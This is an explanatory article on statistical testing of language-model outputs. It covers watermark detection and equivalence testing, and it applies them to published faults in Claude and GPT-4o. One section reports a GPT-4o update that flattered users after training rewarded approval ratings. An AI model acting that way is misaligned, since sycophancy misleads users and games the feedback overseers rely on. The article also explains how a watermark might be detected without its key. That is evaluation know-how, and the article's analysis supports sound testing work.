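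Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 70 percent and "grey" 30 percent. The four possible pairs of values are equally likely.

| Value of "overcast" | Value of "grey" | Chance of "overcast" | Chance that the winner has a value of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 91% | 91% |
| 0 | 1 | 49% | 51% |
| Average | | 70% | 60.5% |

In the third row, "grey" wins only if both candidates are "grey", which happens 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In the fourth, "overcast" wins only if both are "overcast", which happens 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The key changes the probabilities in any particular sentence, but averaged over all possible keys, "overcast" still wins 70 percent of the time. In this sense, the watermark doesn't distort the model's distribution.

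This balance depends on having two candidates per match. With three, the pattern would be stronger, but "overcast" would win only 68 percent of the time on average. SynthID-Text instead strengthens the pattern by adding rounds. The winners of the first round are then matched in pairs, and the key supplies new values for each round.

To detect the watermark, someone with the key looks up the value of each word in the text. Without a watermark, half of these values should be 1. With a single round and choices like the one above, the expected share is 60.5 percent. In 100 such words, 60.5 ones instead of 50 is 2.1 standard deviations above chance. The number of standard deviations grows with the square root of the length, so 400 words give 242 ones instead of 200, or 4.2 standard deviations. Text without a watermark would reach that level about once in 75,000 cases.

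The amount of text needed to detect a watermark also depends on how much choice the model has. If only one word can follow, as "Mathematica" follows "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", both candidates are the same and choosing between them provides no evidence of a watermark. If the model has a choice at only one word in four and the detector weights all words equally, the same evidence takes 16 times as much text. Watermarks are therefore harder to detect in computer code and factual passages. They are also harder to detect in text a model has only proofread, since most of the words are the original writer's.

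### Anthropic's watermark

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would carry the watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act. In early September, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* named two supported models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A later version of the page lists more than a dozen, including several older models. According to that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the watermark if a user changes the temperature or similar settings.

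Anthropic says that very short passages may contain too little text for a reliable signal, but neither version of the page gives a minimum length. The often-mentioned threshold of 200 tokens comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed. According to PPC Land (2026), the Code requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens and describes current techniques as having at least basic reliability at that length.

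Results for an older kind of watermark suggest that this is realistic. Its key divides the vocabulary into two groups at each token and makes the model favour one of them. According to an engineering guide, *LLM Output Watermarking and AI Content Provenance*, a detector can identify about 98 percent of watermarked texts of 200 tokens while wrongly flagging about 3 in 100,000 ordinary ones. To keep false flags that rare, it flags a text only if at least 129 of the 200 tokens come from the favoured group, compared with an average of 100 in ordinary text. These results may not apply to Claude, which uses a different method.

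A detected mark doesn't prove that Claude wrote the text, because Claude can also leave one when it translates or heavily edits someone else's work. The detector is available only to approved organisations, such as regulators, researchers and some businesses that have to check their own Claude output.

The watermark can confound a comparison of two versions of Claude. If only the new version has it, a test that uses the key will tell their outputs apart even if Anthropic has changed nothing else.

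### Looking for a watermark without the key

Readers in Goedecke's quiz did little or no better than guessing when they tried to identify watermarked answers, but a statistical test may detect a watermark without its key. Gao and colleagues' MMD test detected the older kind of watermark by comparing watermarked answers with ordinary ones from the same model.

That watermark is easier to detect than SynthID-Text because it changes the model's distribution even on average. At the strength Gao and colleagues used, the average chance of "overcast" in the example above would fall from 70 to 63 percent if the key favoured each word half the time.

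With the two-candidate tournament, the result depends on how the tester collects the answers. If the tester uses each prompt only once, the key usually supplies new values for each choice and the answers look like ordinary random ones, so the rank-based test should miss this watermark completely.

Repeating a prompt makes the watermark easier to detect, because the same words precede every answer and the key's values are therefore the same. If those values favour "overcast", it will be the first word in 91 percent of answers instead of 70 percent. About 52 answers from each version are enough to detect this difference with 80 percent power. A provider can prevent this by omitting the watermark whenever the same preceding words have occurred recently.

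This method requires answers from the model without its watermark. A tester without them could slightly change the end of the prompt and see whether the probability of "overcast" jumps. But small changes in wording often affect a language model's output even without a watermark.

### Allowing for harmless variation

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" It answered "yes" 87.0 percent of the time. When they wrote the name as "R.A. Fisher", it answered "yes" 94.8 percent of the time. In one description of the experiment, the second version also ends with "Was he a great man?", so the periods may not explain the whole difference. The researchers collected 168,700 answers to each question, but about 210 per question would have been enough to detect the difference with 80 percent power.

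A sensitive test will correctly detect a change in word choice that no reader would notice, but the change may not matter to anyone. A tester who wants to ignore changes this small needs a baseline that includes them. Acharyya and colleagues propose such a baseline for yes-or-no questions.

1. Write several versions of a question that should all mean the same.
2. Ask the model each version many times and calculate the share of "yes" answers.
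3. Do the same for the question under test.
4. Find the smallest gap between its share and any of the others, and report a difference only if that gap exceeds a limit.

Suppose five versions of a question give shares of 84, 87, 90, 93 and 95 percent, and the limit is 3 points. If a new question has a share of 94 percent, it is 1 point from the nearest of these shares, so the test detects no difference. If its share is 70 percent, it is 14 points from the nearest, so the test detects a difference.

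Within a fixed budget, the tester must balance the number of rephrasings against the number of answers to each. With too few rephrasings, a harmless one may fall outside the range and cause a false alarm. With too many, each share is less precise, and one may fall close to the tested share by chance, hiding a real difference. Acharyya and colleagues use a small pilot to estimate the range, then choose both numbers and the limit together. Their guarantee against false alarms is only approximate and improves as the number of answers grows.

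The same idea could help compare two versions of a model. The tester would ask the old version several rephrasings of each question and check whether the new version's share falls within their range. However, this check could miss a small change that affects every question. If the new version says "yes" 3 points more often on each of 1,000 questions, every share might stay within its range even though the average has clearly moved. It is safer to test the average over all questions as well.

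The baseline for harmless variation can come from differences in hardware instead of wording. Karvonen and colleagues set DiFR's threshold using trusted copies of the model, which can run on different chips. A broader baseline prevents some false alarms but makes small real changes easier to miss. For one Qwen model, including two kinds of chip widened the range of harmless variation so much that a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect. DiFR detected the increase much more easily when the tester and the provider used the same kind of chip.

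*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares the meanings of answers rather than their wording. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should have almost the same embedding, so the test would find little or no difference if a model switched from one to the other.

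One method measures how similar the original answers are to one another and to the answers given after a change. A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the difference between these two sets of similarities. The test shuffles the answers rather than the similarities because each answer contributes to many similarities. With 20 answers per condition, there are 190 pairs of original answers and 400 pairs that match an original answer with one given after the change, but only 40 independent answers.

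This baseline covers only the random variation between answers to one prompt. If adding dots to a name makes the model answer "yes" more often, the meanings of its answers have changed too, and with enough data the test will detect it. The results also depend on the embedding. If it captures tone as well as meaning, the test could flag a harmless change of style. The test could also miss a dangerous mistake if the embedding gives "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" nearly the same vector.

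## Interpreting a test that finds no difference

A test may find no significant difference between two conditions for four reasons. The conditions may produce the same outputs, the tester may have collected too little data, the test may not measure what changed, or the change may affect only cases that the tester did not sample.

Researchers often conclude that there is no difference without ruling out other explanations. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, cites a survey of one psychology journal in which about 38 percent of the articles with nonsignificant results did this. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original. None included a predefined limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and five included too little information for a numerical check. Singh concludes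 that the evidence published with the claims does not support them, but does not call any of them false.

### Checking each explanation

A tester can check whether there was enough data by calculating the minimum detectable effect, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports this effect size beside each null result. In one, the estimated effect was −0.088 standard deviations and the minimum detectable effect was 0.144. If the true effect had been 0.05, the test would have detected it only about 16 percent of the time.

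More data won't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Singh compared original and compressed models on public benchmarks, across 1,707 combinations of model and task. In 145 of these, the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they got different questions right. A test that compares only average accuracy would find no difference in any of the 145. Some of the changes may be random variation, which a tester can check for by running the original model twice.

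The best check on a test's sensitivity is a planted difference, a change of known size that the tester makes on purpose. Suppose the old version answers 80 percent of questions correctly and a fall of 2 points would matter. The tester collects a second set of answers from the old version, replaces 2.5 percent of the correct ones with wrong ones, and runs the whole test on this set as if it came from a new version.

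Detecting one planted difference is weak evidence that a test is sensitive, because a test with 50 percent power will detect about half of them. If the tester repeats the exercise 20 times with fresh answers, a test with 80 percent power should detect about 16 of the planted differences, while one with 50 percent power has a 6 percent chance of detecting 14 or more. The tester should also run some trials with nothing planted, to count false alarms.

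Researchers can also use a planted difference to check the raters. *SynthID-Image* (2025) had people look for visible flaws in images with and without a watermark. It mixed in dummy images and excluded anyone who identified fewer than 70 percent of the dummies correctly.

Sometimes a real difference in the data can show that a test is sensitive enough to detect small differences. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of routing text within a language model and found that five designs predicted text about equally well, with every pair within 0.03 on a standard measure of prediction error. An insensitive measurement could also have produced this result, but the same method clearly distinguished another design whose error was 0.033 lower.

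The planted difference has to resemble the change that the tester is worried about, because a test that detects wrong facts may still miss flattery. The planted difference also has to appear in the kinds of cases where that change would occur. Even then, it can't show that the sample leaves out something users do. To check for such gaps, the tester has to compare the sample with real use, including the mix of tasks and languages, the length of conversations, the platform and the time of day. For example, if every answer in the sample came from a new conversation, even a large sample won't show a fault that appears only when a user returns to an old one.

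If the test passes all of these checks, any remaining difference is probably small. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring every case. A developer can sometimes settle the question by inspecting the system. If two servers run the same model with the same software, settings and hardware, their outputs have the same distribution, whatever a test on a sample finds.

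### Testing for equivalence

A tester who wants to claim that two versions are practically the same needs an equivalence test. The most common kind, TOST (two one-sided tests), has four steps.

1. Before collecting data, state the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Measure the difference and its standard error.
3. Calculate the 90 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the measured difference.
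4. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the stated limits.

Suppose a developer decides that a change of 3 percentage points in accuracy would matter, then gives both versions the same 1,000 questions. The old version answers 800 correctly and the new one 795, a fall of 0.5 points. Only the old version was right on 45 questions, and only the new one was right on 40, so their results differed on 8.5 percent of the questions. The standard error is about √(0.085 ÷ 1,000), or 0.92 points. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.02 points to a gain of 1.02. Because the interval lies within 3 points of zero, the developer can claim equivalence.

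With a limit of 2 points, the same data would narrowly fail. A developer who had not chosen the limit beforehand could then have picked 2.1 and claimed success.

The procedure uses a 90 percent interval because it combines two tests at the 5 percent level, one to rule out a fall of 3 points or more and the other to rule out a gain of that size. Both must succeed, so if the true difference is 3 points or more in either direction, a developer will wrongly claim equivalence at most 5 percent of the time. Someone who cares only about a loss of quality can use just the lower end of the interval.

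Lakens recommends considering the equivalence test together with an ordinary significance test, which gives four possible results.

| Significantly different from zero? | Interval within the limits? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Any difference is too small to matter |
| Yes | Yes | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter |
| Yes | No | There is a difference, and it may matter |
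| No | No | The test is inconclusive |

Two conditions can be practically equivalent even if there is probably a small difference between them. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners rated the sound produced by two systems on a five-point scale, and the average ratings differed by 0.115. The researchers had set 0.25 as the limit for practical equivalence. The standard error was 0.069, so the 90 percent interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. There was probably a slight difference, but it was smaller than the limit.

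### How much data equivalence takes

When the true difference is zero, an equivalence test with 80 percent power needs about 17.1/Δ² outputs per condition, where Δ is the limit in standard deviations. For a limit of 0.2, that is 429 outputs per condition, compared with 392 for an ordinary test to detect a difference of the same size. If the true difference is 0.1, halfway to the limit, the equivalence test needs about 1,240 outputs per condition.

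Using the same questions for both versions reduces these numbers, as it does in an ordinary test. The number needed then depends on how often the versions disagree about a question. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but they disagreed on 17.7 percent of the problems. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems.

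Even 2,730 problems is too few. When the true difference is zero, chance can push the result past the limit in either direction, and Singh's formula accounts for only one. The test would therefore have 60 percent power instead of the intended 80. Lakens's formula, which accounts for both directions, gives about 3,780 problems. This correction strengthens Singh's main criticism, because the sample sizes behind published claims fall even further short.

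### Choosing the limit

An equivalence test means little unless its limit is meaningful. Ideally, the limit is based on evidence about what people notice or care about. In medicine, for example, *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a limit of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, chosen because that is the point at which patients with back pain say they feel slightly better instead of the same. A developer could similarly measure how much a model's accuracy has to fall before users complete fewer tasks.

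Without such evidence, researchers often base the limit on how much the scores vary. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set a limit of 3 points on a 100-point scale because that was about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the typical disagreement between raters. These reasons are sensible for an average rating, but people may also disagree about things that matter a great deal.

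Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for setting a limit use the smallest difference they have the resources to test for. With 100 outputs per condition, that would be about 0.41 standard deviations. This approach at least makes researchers state a limit, but those who collect the least data get the widest limits. A developer with 100 outputs per version could call two versions equivalent even though users would easily notice the difference between them.

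Another option is to skip the choice and report the narrowest limits that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of whether language models can report on their own computation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* does too, but warns that the limits only bound the effect and don't establish equivalence. One of its results had a narrowest limit of 0.427 standard deviations, which the paper treats as inconclusive.

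Small losses can also accumulate. If a developer compares each release only with the one before it and allows accuracy to drop by up to 3 points, five releases that each lose 1 point may all pass, even though the fifth is 5 points worse than the original version. Also comparing each release with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

### The live test of Google's watermark

Google DeepMind ran one of the largest tests to find no difference. It added its SynthID-Text watermark, which uses a secret key to influence word choice, to some of its Gemini chatbot's answers and compared users' ratings. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, the researchers analysed about 20 million answers, and users rated quality with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rates for watermarked and ordinary answers differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down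 rates by 0.02 percent. *Watermarking* (2026) describes the result as no statistically significant degradation.

Most people never rate an answer, so the sample for comparing ratings is smaller than 20 million. Axios doesn't report how many answers were rated, and that number determines how small a difference the result can rule out. The table shows some possibilities, assuming that half the answers had the watermark, 80 percent of ratings were thumbs-up, and ratings were independent.

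| Share of answers rated | Ratings per condition | 90% interval for the difference in approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | ± 0.09 points |
| 1% | 100,000 | ± 0.29 points |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | ± 0.93 points |

Even if users rated only one answer in a thousand, the experiment would rule out a drop of more than about 1 percentage point in the share of ratings that were positive. That is strong evidence that the watermark did not make Gemini's answers noticeably less popular overall.

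The table treats the published rates as shares of the rated answers. If they are instead shares of all answers, a difference of 0.02 percentage points would have been statistically significant unless users gave a thumbs-down to more than 5 percent of Gemini's answers, which seems high for an optional button. A very uneven split between the conditions could also explain why the difference was not significant. If the rates are shares of ratings, the two differences should be equal, but a single difference of about 0.015 could have been rounded to the published 0.01 and 0.02.

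The experiment doesn't show whether users could tell watermarked answers from unwatermarked ones. Axios reports that users didn't notice a difference in quality or usefulness, but they saw one answer at a time and nobody asked them to look for a watermark. They might have found the two kinds different but liked them equally. The ratings also come from people who chose to give them, and these people may use Gemini differently from everyone else.

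An average can also hide a loss in one kind of task. If programming answers received 5 percent of the ratings and approval of them fell by 5 points, overall approval would fall by 0.25 points, which is within the margin of error for 100,000 ratings per condition.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) compared answers to the same prompts with and without a watermark, and compared two runs without a watermark as a control. On 364 programming problems, 61.8 percent of watermarked answers passed the tests, compared with 61.4 percent of ordinary ones. The interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to +2.1 points, so watermarking is unlikely to lower the pass rate by more than 1.4 points on problems like these. In text answers to 500 prompts, the similarity between a watermarked answer and an ordinary one was 0.946, compared with 0.945 between two ordinary answers.

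A language-model judge also compared the text answers, and the watermarked ones had a win rate of 50.1 percent, with an interval from 48.4 to 51.8. The judge called most pairs a tie, so even a clear preference among the rest would barely change this rate. If 85 percent were ties, each counted as half a win, a 60 to 40 preference among the rest would bring the overall rate to only 51.5 percent, which is still within the interval. Testing the judge on pairs with a planted difference would show whether it declared ties because the answers were equally good or because it wasn't sensitive enough.

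### The Claude faults of 2025

The routing fault that began in August 2025 initially affected 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. If requests sent to the wrong servers had succeeded 60 percent of the time instead of 80 (invented figures), overall success would have fallen by 0.16 percentage points. A test on live requests would have needed about 980,000 requests per condition to detect that drop. In the worst hour, when the fault affected 16 percent of requests, about 2,600 per condition would have been enough. A test that ran only on correctly configured servers would not have detected the fault in either period.

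The fault was more visible to users than these averages suggest. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. After one request went to a wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some people got many bad answers while others got none. Two other faults began in late August and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic found the resulting complaints confusing and contradictory, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

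The same routing could have misled a tester. If each request had gone to a server independently of the others, 300 requests at the initial rate would have had a 91 percent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. If all 300 had belonged to one session and stayed on one server, the chance would have been about 0.8 percent.

Three of the four explanations therefore fit this case. Testing did not cover enough of the live system, the evaluations were noisy, and they partly measured the wrong thing. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and could still complete the task, so the evaluations could miss those mistakes. Afterwards, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. It has also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, which is similar to testing with a planted difference that uses a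 real fault.

### The Claude Code changes of 2026

Anthropic attributed the complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 to three separate causes. One was a change on 4 March, when the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten the wait for answers. Its tests had already found a slight loss of intelligence, rather than no difference. The company considered the loss acceptable, but users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A statistical test can measure a loss like this, but people have to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

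The second cause was a bug introduced on 26 March that affected only sessions in which the user had been away for more than an hour. The system should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, but it did so at every later turn too, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human reviewers, automated tests and employees' use of the product all failed to reveal the bug. This is mainly a case of unsampled conditions, since a tester who starts a new session for every task would never trigger it. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so the tested system did not behave like the one that many customers used.

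The last cause was the instruction to write shorter answers, which passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic does not give the starting score or the number of tasks. If success fell from 70 to 67 percent, a test with separate tasks for each condition would need about 3,800 tasks per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. With 500 per condition, the chance would be about 17 percent. If both conditions used the same tasks and their results differed on 15 percent of them, the test would need only about 1,300 tasks.

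Too little data could therefore explain why the earlier evaluations showed no drop. But the drop appeared in only one of the broader evaluations, so the earlier set may also have lacked the kind of task that the instruction harmed. Running that broader evaluation again on new tasks, with and without the instruction, would show whether the drop was real. Running the earlier evaluations with many more tasks would then help to distinguish between the two explanations.

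### The GPT-4o update of 2025

None of OpenAI's routine evaluations covered sycophancy. That explains its failure to stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update better than too little data does.

The A/B test also relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had used in a new training signal. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattering people, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test based on approval. For the same reason, the thumbs ratings in the SynthID experiment can't show that answers stayed equally honest or accurate.

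Some expert testers had felt that the model was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to check for sycophancy. OpenAI could have followed up by writing down what seemed wrong and having raters score new answers for it without knowing which version wrote them. Instead, it gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

OpenAI also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have caused the problem in combination. Finding no difference when testing each change separately does not rule out a difference when the changes are combined.

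### What user complaints can show

Users were right in all of these cases, but the cases are not a fair sample of complaints, because a company is more likely to publish a detailed account after finding a fault than after finding nothing. People also complain when they run into a difficult task, read that others are unhappy, or know that a new version has been released.

Suppose a service gets noticeably worse in 5 percent of weeks, and complaints rise sharply in 80 percent of those weeks and 20 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 weeks, complaints would rise in 40 of the 50 weeks when the service got worse and in 190 of the other 950. The probability that the service got worse, given a rise in complaints, is therefore 40 ÷ 230, or about 17 percent. In this invented example, a rise in complaints more than triples the probability that the service got worse, but most rises are still false alarms.

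Complaints become much stronger evidence when a developer follows them up with a test. The developer can write new prompts like the ones users reported and run both versions on them many times. Running only the reported prompts would exaggerate the problem, because users picked them for their bad answers. The developer can also check whether complaints are concentrated on one platform, date or type of session. In 2025, Anthropic found that complaints about Claude Opus 3 matched a fault it had already identified in Haiku 3.5, and it withdrew the faulty code from Opus 3 too. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there.

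### When a significant difference is too small to matter

The opposite mistake is to treat every statistically significant difference as important. With a million outputs per condition, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.004 standard deviations. A detector that used the same score to judge single outputs would be right at most 50.08 percent of the time. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for effects too small to matter to be significant, so it reported limits on the size of the effect instead.

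Statistically significant differences can appear even between two copies of the same design. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* trained one of its designs twice, changing only the random seed. The copies' prediction errors differed by 0.013, with a 95 percent interval from 0.005 to 0.021. This difference was significant, but it was less than half of the 0.03 the study used as its main limit for equivalence.

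A report of a significant difference should therefore give the size of the difference, with a confidence interval, in units that readers can connect to how the system is used. "Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.3" is more useful than a p-value of 0.001. A small difference can still matter if the outcome is serious. If a service answers 10 million questions a day and the share of dangerous answers rises from 0.01 to 0.02 percent, users will receive 1,000 more dangerous answers every day.
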